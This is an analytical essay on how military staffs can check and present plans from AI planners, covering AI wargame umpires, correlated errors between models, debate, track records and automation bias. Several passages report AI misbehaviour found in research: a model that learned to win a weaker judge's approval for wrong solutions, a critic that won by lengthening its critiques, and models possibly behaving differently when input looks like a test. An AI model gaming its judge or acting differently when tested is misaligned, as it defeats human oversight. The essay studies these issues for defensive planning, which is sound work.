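Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, tested how much the choice of method matters when the umpire is an AI. He took 378 actions from nine games about the aftermath of the real July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents. For each action, the player had stated the odds of success, the umpire had set a target number, and a 20-sided die had decided the result. Epstein kept the actions and dice rolls fixed and had AI umpires rule on them again. Some umpires started from a target in the rulebook and could adjust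 it, while others set the target themselves. He then ran the same umpires a second time and counted how many actions changed from success to failure or back.

| AI umpire | Adjusts the rulebook's target | Sets its own target |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.9% changed | 15.9% changed |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% changed | 13.5% changed |

An umpire not bound by a rulebook therefore reversed its ruling about one time in seven. Replacing it with a model from another company raised that rate by only about three percentage points, so a headquarters that wants steadier rulings would gain more from a rulebook than from looking for a better model. Three experts in military law took a similar approach for *WARBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of military decisions. They broke legal principles into checklists that a language model uses to grade each plan.

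Overall success rates can hide these reversals. A panel of four AI umpires ruled differently from the rulebook on 40 of the 378 actions, but because the differences ran in both directions, the number of successes rose by only eight. None of the umpires ever reported being unsure, and wide disagreement within the panel did not predict which rulings would differ from the rulebook's.

Conclusions that depended on few rulings were the least stable. One of the original exercise's findings rested on 15 rulings, and its frequency changed every time Epstein reran an umpire. Another rested on 190 rulings and changed in only one game on one repeat. Epstein measured consistency, not accuracy, because nobody knows the correct rulings, so an umpire that always made the same mistake would have scored perfectly.

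The outcome of a war game of the convoy depends almost entirely on whether the umpire rules that the reserves leave the bridge. Rather than let an umpire settle that with a single roll, the staff should play the game twice, once with the reserves leaving and once with them staying.

### People war-game what survives

Thirty-six hours is too short for a large wargame. The U.S. Air Force's *WarMatrix*, a set of slides on the service's new wargaming software, gives 12 to 18 months as the time for a traditional one. Even with that software, an Air Force game in March 2026 took two weeks and more than 150 participants, according to the service's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability*. The convoy staff can spare perhaps three hours and six people, which is enough for the action, reaction and counteraction wargame that staffs have always played.

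The officer who plays the enemy should not have read the plan. She gets only the reports that enemy scouts would send, and she explains each decision aloud. Suppose scouts report engines on the northern road in the sixth hour, and she starts to suspect that the attack at the bridge is a feint because it has been loud but has gained no ground. Even if she doesn't move her reserves, the staff has learned that these signs might give the feint away.

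The staff has also learned to watch for the reserves moving, which a drone over the bridge could report. After seven hours the trucks will be 105 km out, with ample fuel to turn round. If they turned back then, they would reach the depot 14 hours after setting off, with 22 hours left to try the direct road against an enemy who now knows that a convoy is coming. The planner calculated its 88% without this option, so the staff has to enter it in the simulator and run the plan again.

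## Checking without an explanation: independent systems and past performance

The convoy staff has a one-sentence explanation, a test of that explanation and several hundred simulated marches, but the recommendation still depends on a single planner's forecast about the enemy's reserves. Staffs will have even less evidence when nobody can explain a strange plan in the time available. They can then compare the plan with what other systems produce, or look at how well the planner's earlier strange plans have done.

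### The artillery comparison

Hill and Blair propose giving the same problem to several AI systems developed separately with different algorithms or training data. If the systems' answers match, the plan goes to the commander, and if they conflict, people investigate why. Hill and Blair call these two rules calibration by consensus and calibration by disagreement.

Both rules come from field artillery. A fire mission goes ahead only when separately calculated firing data match within a set tolerance. Gunners also expect their first rounds to miss and correct their aim based on where the shells land.

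Comparing calculations works for guns because the physics is well known and, for a given shell, charge and trajectory, there is practically one right answer. For a relief convoy, one planner might send the trucks north behind a feint while another sends them down the direct road at dawn under smoke, and both plans could be good. Someone would also have to decide what counts as a match, because two plans that use the same road but divide the escort differently may have very different chances of success.

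Agreement can mislead even in gunnery. If the observer reports the wrong grid square, both calculations will be correct and agree, but all the shells will land in the wrong place. The same could happen with the convoy, because two planners that read the same intelligence summary may both wrongly accept that the reserves will stay at the bridge.

Correcting artillery fire is a looser parallel. An observer who can see both the shell burst and the target knows the size and direction of the error. When two planners disagree, the staff knows only that their plans differ, and cannot see how far off either one is until the trucks have left.

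Engineers who compare the results of several programs usually design the system to do something safe when the results conflict. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes two such systems. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, conflicting results from two programs turned the signals red. On the Airbus A310, conflicting results disconnected the slat and flap controls, and the crew could still land using backup procedures. A headquarters rarely has a safe default like these, because a garrison may run out of supplies while it waits for planners to agree.

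### What a second opinion is worth

In the earlier example, one review passed 18 good plans and 24 bad ones, so a plan that passed was 43% likely to be better than the staff's own. If a second system has the same pass rates, 90% for good plans and 30% for bad ones, and makes its mistakes independently,

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{passes both}) = \frac{18 \times 0.9}{18 \times 0.9 + 24 \times 0.3} = \frac{16.2}{23.4} \approx 69\%.$$

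If the second system repeats every mistake, it passes all 42 plans and the figure stays at 43%.

Real systems fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the chance that two systems both accept the same false claim. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their error rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors,

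$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two systems each wrongly approve 30% of bad plans and their errors are independent, both systems will wrongly approve the same 9% of bad plans. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, which Gorbett and colleagues measured between models of the same family, that share rises to almost 17%. The table applies the same correlation to mistakes about good plans.

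| Correlation between the reviewers' mistakes | Chance that a plan passing both is good |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 69% |
| 0.26 (models from different families) | 59% |
| 0.36 (models from the same family) | 56% |
| 1 (identical mistakes) | 43% |

None of these figures reaches the 75% that the staff needs in that example.

A rejection is more informative than an approval. If the second system rejects a plan, the chance that the plan is good drops to about 10%, and this figure is the same for every correlation below 1. A higher correlation only makes rejections rarer. Of the 42 plans, an independent reviewer would reject about 19, and one with a correlation of 0.36 would reject about 12. Shared mistakes therefore weaken calibration by consensus much more than calibration by disagreement.

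### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers tried a similar remedy decades ago, called N-version programming. Several people write the same program separately, and the system acts on the output that most of the programs produce. The method is as reliable as promised only if the programs fail on different inputs, and Knight and Leveson tested whether they do.

Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with one another, then ran the programs on a million random cases.

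Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as expected if they had failed independently at the same rates. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Many of the shared faults were misunderstandings that any of the students might have had. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot about 180 degrees. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of them.

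Some advocates of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and its designers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how people develop the software would do little to prevent shared failures. The experiment's original claim covered only one problem and allowed that voting could still improve reliability, though by less than the theory predicts.

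One explanation Knight and Leveson offer is that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. Predicting whether an enemy commander will abandon a bridge is probably hard for all planners, however different their software.

### Different models with similar mistakes

Language models may share even more mistakes than the students did, because their developers train them on much of the same text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models had more mistakes in common, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A headquarters that buys the two most accurate models may therefore get less independence than it would from two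 less accurate ones.

Adding more models helps surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. If $k$ models have an average error correlation of $\bar\phi$, their votes are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent ones. The correlation was 0.39, so nine votes were worth about 2.2, and no number of similar models could be worth more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent voters would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the supposed errors may be cases on which reasonable people differ.

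Measuring how often pairs of models fail together can also understate the risk that all of them fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, about two and a half times the rate that the correlations between pairs predicted. The exact ratio is uncertain because that 5.2% is only 17 problems.

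Choosing models from different families did little to reduce shared errors when Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, reading their verdicts on true and false claims from their internal activations. Mixing families lowered the correlation between models from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activations, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' accuracy mattered at least as much as their family, so a staff should not accept a clearly weaker second planner just because it comes from a different family.

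Gorbett and colleagues also offer a check that needs no answer key, which asks both systems about each claim and, separately, about its opposite. The convoy staff could ask each planner whether the reserves can reach the northern road within four hours and, in a fresh session, whether they need longer. If both planners answer yes to both questions, they share at least one mistake. But the check misses a shared mistake if both planners accept a false claim and reject its opposite. In tests on the models' written answers, the check exposed shared mistakes in at least 11% of the claims that both models accepted, while up to 37% of those claims were false.

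Agreement between repeated runs of one model is even weaker evidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed hard science questions that were each answered 50 times. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and newer ones would get more of these questions right, but any model can repeat a mistake. The convoy planner chose the northern road in 27 of its 30 runs, which shows that it is consistent but is only weak evidence that the road is a good choice.

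Most of these experiments used questions with known answers, while a staff mainly needs forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' predictions on 568 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If two reviewers' errors were that correlated, a plan that passed both would be good only 47% of the time. Part of this correlation may come from events nobody could have foreseen, because two excellent forecasters who both give a 60% chance will always miss by the same amount. Still, because human forecasters' errors are typically much less correlated, an intelligence officer may be a more independent check than a third model.

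That officer should work from the raw reports, without seeing the planner's output. The staff can set up a second planner the same way and have a different person write its scenario. Otherwise someone may copy the assumption about the reserves into that scenario, as happened with the second simulator.

### How agreement can filter out new plans

A rule that requires agreement may discard the kind of plan that a headquarters wanted an AI planner to find. Suppose each of two planners finds a certain good but unusual plan in one search out of ten. If they search independently, the second will find it in only a tenth of the cases where the first does, and the rule will discard it in the rest. An obvious plan, such as taking the direct road, will pass easily because every planner will produce it.

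*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that a majority vote can discard correct answers. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Kim and colleagues found a related problem when one model grades another. The grader underrates more accurate models because it marks their correct answers wrong when its own answer is wrong.

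In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue more broadly that when armies rely on similar AI systems, the shared architectures reduce the variety of thinking that commanders need to recognise novelty, deception and surprise. Their argument rests more on military theory than on measurement, but the voting results are consistent with it.

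A staff can avoid much of this loss by giving the second system the finished plan and asking what is wrong with it. Checking a plan is often easier than finding one. The second system should calculate the plan's chance of success from its own data and flag any assumption that conflicts with that data. An intelligence officer can check a specific objection, such as "the reserves have left this bridge twice before", but not a bare vote against the plan.

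### Arguing before a weaker judge

Debate takes this further by having two AI systems argue for opposing answers and having a person or a less capable model decide between them. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The hope is that flaws are easier to point out than to hide, so a judge who could not have produced the plan can still recognise the better argument.

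*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest large experiment, with 507 participants. People chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, then read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. By design, about half started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single adviser arguing for one of the statements did not help; accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

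This is progress, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Combining people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised the result to 65.3%. Group discussion afterwards did not improve it. Officers who have read the arguments for and against the northern road should therefore write down their verdicts before discussing them.

Debate helped AI judges less. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. In panels of three copies of one model, a judge that alone had the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a judge that alone was wrong switched to the right answer 17.7% of the time. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern, most clearly when they had seven members. Mixing models may therefore help more when they discuss a question than when they only vote.

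Developers can also use debate during training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which a model learned to solve mathematics problems by earning approval from a weaker judge. Trained alone, the model learned to win approval for wrong solutions. With a critic attacking each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic. The critic needed a word limit because the judge favoured longer critiques. Without the limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time. A tired officer may also favour the longer argument, so a page limit for each side seems wise.

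Whether a critic helps depends on both the critic and the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. Debate helped in three pairs, where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and judges tended to summarise its objections without checking them. A single critique achieved almost as much as a full debate with rebuttals, which would save time for a staff with 36 hours. If the critic objects that a culvert on the northern road is too weak, the useful response is to ask an engineer to check it.

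Earlier results were mixed and suggest caution about relying on a single strong adviser. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which AI judges agreed more often with stronger single advisers and became less accurate as a result. Debate also has a weakness in planning, because neither side will challenge a false premise that both accept. If the system arguing for the direct road also assumes that the reserves will stay at the bridge, the judge will never hear that they might leave.

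Two amateur chess trials give a rough idea of what happens when some advisers are dishonest. In each game, three much stronger players advised a weak player against a computer, but two of them secretly wanted him to lose. The player in the first game won, although he ended up 70% sure that one of the liars was the honest adviser. He also rejected a sacrifice that the honest adviser thought would win, because it looked suspicious. A headquarters that suspects its planner could likewise reject a sound but strange plan.

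The player in the second game was a beginner with much stronger advisers, and he lost. Short of time, he followed a dishonest adviser into a disastrous capture while the honest one insisted that it was a blunder. He had also misunderstood the rules of the trial and expected only one liar. Two games prove very little, but they illustrate a difficulty for debate, because a beginner can follow an appeal to general principles but could not follow the lines of play on which the honest adviser's case depended.

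### What a good record can establish

Hill and Blair also want trust to grow from results, as Sherman's trust in Grant did. The number of results needed depends on the standard. Suppose a headquarters will follow strange plans only if more than 75% of them are better than its own. Eleven good ones in a row would show this with 95% confidence, since a planner at exactly 75% would manage such a run only

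$$0.75^{11} \approx 4\%$$

of the time. Such runs are rare even for a good planner. If 85% of its strange plans are better, the headquarters would need about 100 of them to have a good chance of proving that the share is above 75%. At one strange plan a week, that takes two years, and the vendor will probably have replaced the model by then.

A short record can also hide serious faults. All 27 of Knight and Leveson's programs had passed 200 acceptance tests before the experiment, and 21 of them later failed at least once. A program that fails in one case out of a hundred still has a 13% chance of passing 200 tests. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible amount of testing can show that software fails rarely enough to be used where lives depend on it, as in an airliner. A headquarters would accept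 a far higher failure rate from a planner, so counting cases could still be useful. Finding comparable cases and knowing how each turned out is harder. If the convoy takes the northern road and arrives, nobody learns whether the direct road would have worked as well.

Exercises can supply more cases, but they differ from war in ways that favour the planner. The data is cleaner, the officers playing the enemy have usually attended the same schools as the staff, and a language model may behave differently if its input looks like a test. A real enemy also learns, so a feint that has worked three times is less likely to work a fourth time. The planner's record may therefore be at its best when its next plan is most likely to fail. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the same planner's results in exercises and in war.

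A planner's success with ordinary plans is weak evidence that its strange ones will work, because the two may depend on different parts of its model. If its simulation wrongly makes slow vehicles hard to spot, a hundred daytime convoys at normal speed will not reveal the error, which may first appear on a slow night march. The Go program KataGo had an outstanding record but still lost to an opponent that led it into building a ring of stones.

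A headquarters should therefore keep a separate record of strange plans, and officers should mark them as strange before anyone knows the result. The record should include plans the staff rejected, which can be played out in later exercises. Otherwise it will contain only plans that survived review, and the AI planner will look more reliable than it is because officers caught its mistakes.

Suppose such a record includes 12 exercises in which the planner proposed a feint, and in nine of them the officers playing the enemy, who had not seen the plan, kept their reserves in place. That is 75%, above the 62.5% required for the northern road, but with only 12 cases the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 91%. The record is still better evidence about the bridge than agreement between two planners would be, because it shows what people did when they were free to move the reserves.

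## Presenting the plan so that the commander neither defers to it nor dismisses it

The convoy staff has worked on the northern plan for hours, but the commander hasn't seen it yet and may have only ten minutes for it. The commander could show automation bias, which is following a machine's advice when it is wrong, or algorithm aversion, which is rejecting the advice when it is right. The staff can encourage either mistake by accident. An officer who opens with "the planner gives this an 88% chance" encourages the commander to defer to the plan, while one who opens with "the computer wants to send the trucks the long way round, at night" makes it sound ridiculous and easy to dismiss.

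Rejecting a machine's output can be as deadly as following it. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their wrong judgement instead. The staff should aim for calibrated trust, which means relying on the system more in the kinds of cases where it is right more often.

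### Cadets who could check the answer themselves

Kahn and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments on how military people respond to AI advice. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one was friendly or hostile. They had to judge by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice pictures, they did ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and each round had a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

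The comparison group was 702 civilians from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main results come from the easier rounds, in which a careful person could work out the answer from the picture.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
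| Did not switch to the AI's right answer | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

These percentages are easy to misread because they are shares of all rounds, including those in which the AI's advice made that mistake impossible. When the advice was wrong, the researchers estimate from their statistical model that cadets had an 8.3% chance of following it and civilians an 18.2% chance.

The 44% and 45% probably don't show strong aversion. If about half of the cadets' 516 rounds had right advice, 229 refusals would mean that they rejected it almost nine times in ten. More likely, the count includes cadets who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. The cadets had identified 77% of the practice pictures correctly. Kahn and colleagues say that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer. The experiment is therefore good evidence that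 these cadets resisted wrong advice better than the civilians did, but weak evidence that either group rejected right advice.

The cadets also changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when told that it was still being tested (4.6%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference. Neither factor noticeably affected the civilians in this sample. The cadets may have done better because West Point teaches them about AI, but they also differed from the civilians in other ways, and Kahn and colleagues do not claim to have proved the cause.

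People may also ignore the machine altogether. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 Australian officer cadets play the gunner of a remote weapon. Each cadet watched 12 clips, about 20 seconds long, in which a stranger carrying a weapon, a camera or a phone approached friendly troops. For each clip, the cadet decided whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those produced by object-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong. Neither the right labels nor the wrong ones made a statistically significant difference to how often the cadets chose correctly.

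The researchers had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, and the cadets could see for themselves what the stranger was holding. With so few participants, the study could also have missed a moderate effect. Unlike the cadets, the convoy's commander cannot check by looking, because no screen can show whether the enemy's reserves will still be at the bridge in ten hours.

### Israeli personnel and the reports from Gaza

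The largest military experiment points towards aversion. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of an AI system used in targeting. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, according to Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). The gap was largest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias. According to the paper's abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

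This shows a preference for human sources, which is not necessarily a mistake. An officer may be right to approve fewer strikes when the recommendation comes from a machine, especially if civilians are nearby. Likewise, if participants deferred no more to the machine than to humans, that doesn't show they were careful enough, since they could have been too quick to approve strikes recommended by either.

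Reports from the war in Gaza seem to describe the opposite behaviour. A reader's comment under Schneier's post quotes a passage from the paper that recounts reports that the Israeli system Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks, and that many operators approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours, compared with more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes each.

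Kahn and colleagues think those early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. Sharma, in *Human-in-the-loop Dilemmas*, notes that some scholars classify Gospel, another Israeli targeting system, as decision support, and that an operator makes the final decision to strike. But that doesn't show how carefully the operator reviews the target first.

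The experiment and the reports could both be accurate. Participants in a study know that researchers are watching, and they have no superior who expects a certain number of approvals a day. If a headquarters orders its operators to accept anything above a certain confidence score, an operator who approves a plan in 20 seconds may simply be following orders. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that procedures that call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants can do harm even if no operator is biased. A well-designed brief is therefore of limited use in a headquarters that punishes delay.

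### What happened when officers planned with AI

The experiments on recognising aircraft and approving strikes tested judgements about a single object. None of them gave people a complete, unfamiliar plan and measured how often they were right to accept it. The nearest evidence comes from planning exercises and a workshop, which had no control groups.

Wilcox and Metcalf describe an Army War College wargame on 18 July 2025 in which one team could use Donovan, the Scale AI system. The organisers discouraged the team from using it at first, and once they allowed it, the team immediately asked for solutions. Donovan's first recommendation looked valid but ignored limits on resources. The team noticed the flaw thirty minutes into play, but one member still objected, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay, which they blame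 on anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first proposal one hears.

One team is weak evidence, but the episode is worrying because the flaw was the same simple kind as the convoy's missing fuel. The plan still influenced the team after they found the flaw, so a staff shouldn't assume that a known error in the planner's work will make everyone more sceptical of the rest.

Officers also seem to use AI most where they are least able to check it. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) describes four exercises at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College in which some students had a language model. Surveys and usage data showed that students used it mainly at the start of planning and outside their own specialities. One artillery officer was much keener to consult it when he had to play a supply or information planner. In the last and largest exercise, many students worked in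 their own fields and often found its output redundant.

An artillery officer is unlikely to notice a mistake in a supply plan, though reviewing one is a sensible way to learn the basics of supply. A convoy brief should therefore identify who checked each part of the plan. For example, "an engineer has inspected the culverts" is much more informative to the commander than "the staff has reviewed the route".

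*How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes a workshop about a Chinese blockade of Taiwan that revealed both hesitation about an AI's advice and a danger of deferring to it. The experts considered a hypothetical AI assistant that proposed military action and explained the likely consequences. They immediately wanted to know how it worked and to compare its advice with that of the people in the room. But one expert likened having an AI at the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table, and an analyst might hesitate to contradict such an adviser. The workshop produced no measurements and did not use a real AI, but its participants were judging proposed courses of action, which is much closer to the convoy problem than identifying aircraft is.

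Officers' stated preferences suggest what else a commander will want to know. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment, in which people rate many invented combinations of features so that researchers can separate the effect of each. In October 2023, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges rated their trust in an AI-enabled military technology used in a large war, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a 0-to-1 scale. Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect, with the highest number lowering trust by 0.31 compared with two deaths or fewer. The highest precision raised trust by 0.11 over moderate precision, full autonomy lowered it by 0.09 compared with shared control, and a high contribution to the mission raised it by only 0.05 over a medium one.

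These officers rated descriptions of a technology and its results. They did not have to decide whether to follow its advice, and people may rely on a system they say they distrust. But a brief that gives the chance of success and leaves out the houses near the bridge omits the kind of information that most affected these officers' trust.

### When an explanation helps the commander

A commander who hears about the northern road will ask why. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found that a clear, confident explanation may not help. Its 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other's mistakes.

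People who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence did better than either people or the AI alone on all three tasks. On the beer reviews, they were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for unaided people and 84% for the AI. Adding an explanation, even one written by a person, did not significantly improve accuracy. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

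For a strange plan, that kind of persuasion can do more harm than good. If an explanation raises the commander's chance of accepting a plan by the same amount whether the plan is good or bad, it helps on average only when the share of good plans is high enough to justify accepting every strange plan unseen. In the earlier example, the required share was 75%, but only 43% of the plans that passed one review were good, so a merely persuasive explanation would make that headquarters worse off.

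*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. The paper gives the example of a maze. If an AI says only that there is a way through, a person has to solve the maze to check. If the AI also highlights a path, the person can trace it and quickly see whether it crosses a wall. Highlighting the words that influenced an AI's opinion of a beer review, however, doesn't let a person verify that opinion in this way.

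Fok and Weld list 29 tests of explanations from earlier research. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone in all five tests where the explanation let them verify the answer, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, the improvement may have come from the AI's answer and confidence alone. However, Fok and Weld sorted the tests themselves from published results, and the tasks differed in other ways too. Even when an explanation can be checked, a bad reason for the northern road doesn't prove that the road is a bad choice, just as a highlighted path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no exit.

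No explanation can let the commander verify the whole convoy plan in advance, because the plan depends on what an enemy officer will decide, but a good explanation can make the plan much easier to check. For example, "The plan works only while the reserves stay at the bridge" gives the intelligence officer something to investigate now and a drone crew something to watch during the march. A list of influential inputs, such as the reserves, the moon and the road report, doesn't tell the commander what to check.

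The Israeli result fits this argument but doesn't confirm it. Participants who received more detailed information may have used it to check the recommendation, or may just have found it reassuring. Either would have closed the gap between human and machine sources.

Army research on unmanned vehicles is more encouraging. *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which participants directed several kinds of unmanned vehicle on missions, with help from a software agent that showed them varying amounts of information. Displays in this line of work can show the agent's plan, its reasoning, the outcome it predicts and how uncertain it is. In a series of Army Research Laboratory experiments on such displays, summarised by Military Embedded Systems, operators given more transparency were better at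 accepting the agent's plan when it was correct and rejecting it when it was incorrect.

Operators in such experiments may have been able to compare the agent's reasoning with what they knew about the mission, as Fok and Weld would recommend. The problems they worked on were also far smaller than a relief operation against an enemy who reacts. More information isn't always better. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. The most effective designs got people to think critically and verify the advice independently.

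### Preparing the brief

The staff should write down its own plan before anyone reads the planner's. This step is among the best supported. Fok and Weld cite several experiments in which people who saw an AI's advice before forming their own view became anchored to it, and Wilcox and Metcalf's wargames led them to recommend thinking first. For the convoy, half an hour is enough to note a route, a timetable, the use of the escort and the main danger. The staff should also note how likely it thinks its own plan is to succeed, because nobody will be able to give an independent estimate after seeing the planner's 88%.

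A drawback of writing a plan first is that people become attached to it. In *Algorithm aversion*, Collins quotes research by Logg and colleagues in which people generally liked algorithmic advice, but less so when they had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the advice less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. A senior commander who has already written a plan may therefore be especially likely to reject a good but unfamiliar one.

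To counter this, the staff should put both plans through the same tests and describe them in the same form. If an opponent has searched for the best reply to the northern plan, the commander also needs to hear how the direct road fares against the best reply to it. The staff could first present them as plan A and plan B without saying which came from the machine. The Israeli experiment suggests that the source can affect people's judgement, but nobody seems to have tested whether hiding it helps with military plans. In this case it would fail because everyone in the room would guess which plan was the machine's. The commander must still learn the source before deciding, along with its past record on strange plans.

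The brief should then state the one assumption on which the choice between the plans depends, and what would prove it false. A long, unranked list of assumptions would hide it. The assumption must be specific enough for someone to check by observation, as in "the reserves stay at the bridge until the tenth hour", which names a force, a place and a time. This step follows from Fok and Weld's argument about checking, but no experiment has tested it with commanders.

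There is better evidence for showing uncertainty, provided the stated confidence matches how often the AI is right. Bansal's participants did well when they could see the AI's confidence, but the researchers had first adjusted the raw scores on the review tasks to match the AI's accuracy. Nobody has made that adjustment to the planner's 88%.

The staff can work out a more honest figure by combining the simulated results, 88% if the reserves stay and 40% if they leave, with the exercise record, in which they stayed 75% of the time. The convoy's overall chance is then

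$$0.75 \times 88\% + 0.25 \times 40\% = 76\%.$$

The interval around that record runs from 47% to 91%, which puts the convoy's chance between about 63% and 84%. That range includes the planner's 70% estimate for the direct road. The northern road is still the better choice on these figures, but its advantage has shrunk from 18 points to six, and the staff can't be sure it exists.

Finally, someone should be assigned to object to the plan. Bansal and colleagues found in a pilot that people relied less on wrong answers when the display also highlighted evidence for the opposite answer, though the highlighting didn't significantly improve accuracy in the main experiment. In the debate experiment by Carro and colleagues, hearing two opposing sides helped people, but hearing a single adviser didn't. Chivvis and Kavanagh suggest that an AI could challenge the leaders' preferred strategy. An AI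 could draft objections to the convoy plan, but an officer would have to check them and be willing to defend them.

The objector should attack whichever plan the staff recommends, including the familiar one. In a headquarters that distrusts its AI planner, it is more important to challenge the familiar plan to take the direct road than the AI's plan to take the northern one. It also helps if the objector speaks before the commander reacts, because few captains will attack a plan the commander has just praised.

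### A draft brief for the convoy

Suppose the winter night lasts 15 hours, so the trucks can finish their 14-hour march in darkness. The staff's brief might then read as follows.

| Item | Text |
|---|---|
| Decision | Choose the convoy's road. The northern road requires us to leave at dusk. |
| Direct road | 120 km with one bridge. The whole escort stays with the trucks. Chance of success 70%, or 55% if the enemy finds the best reply. |
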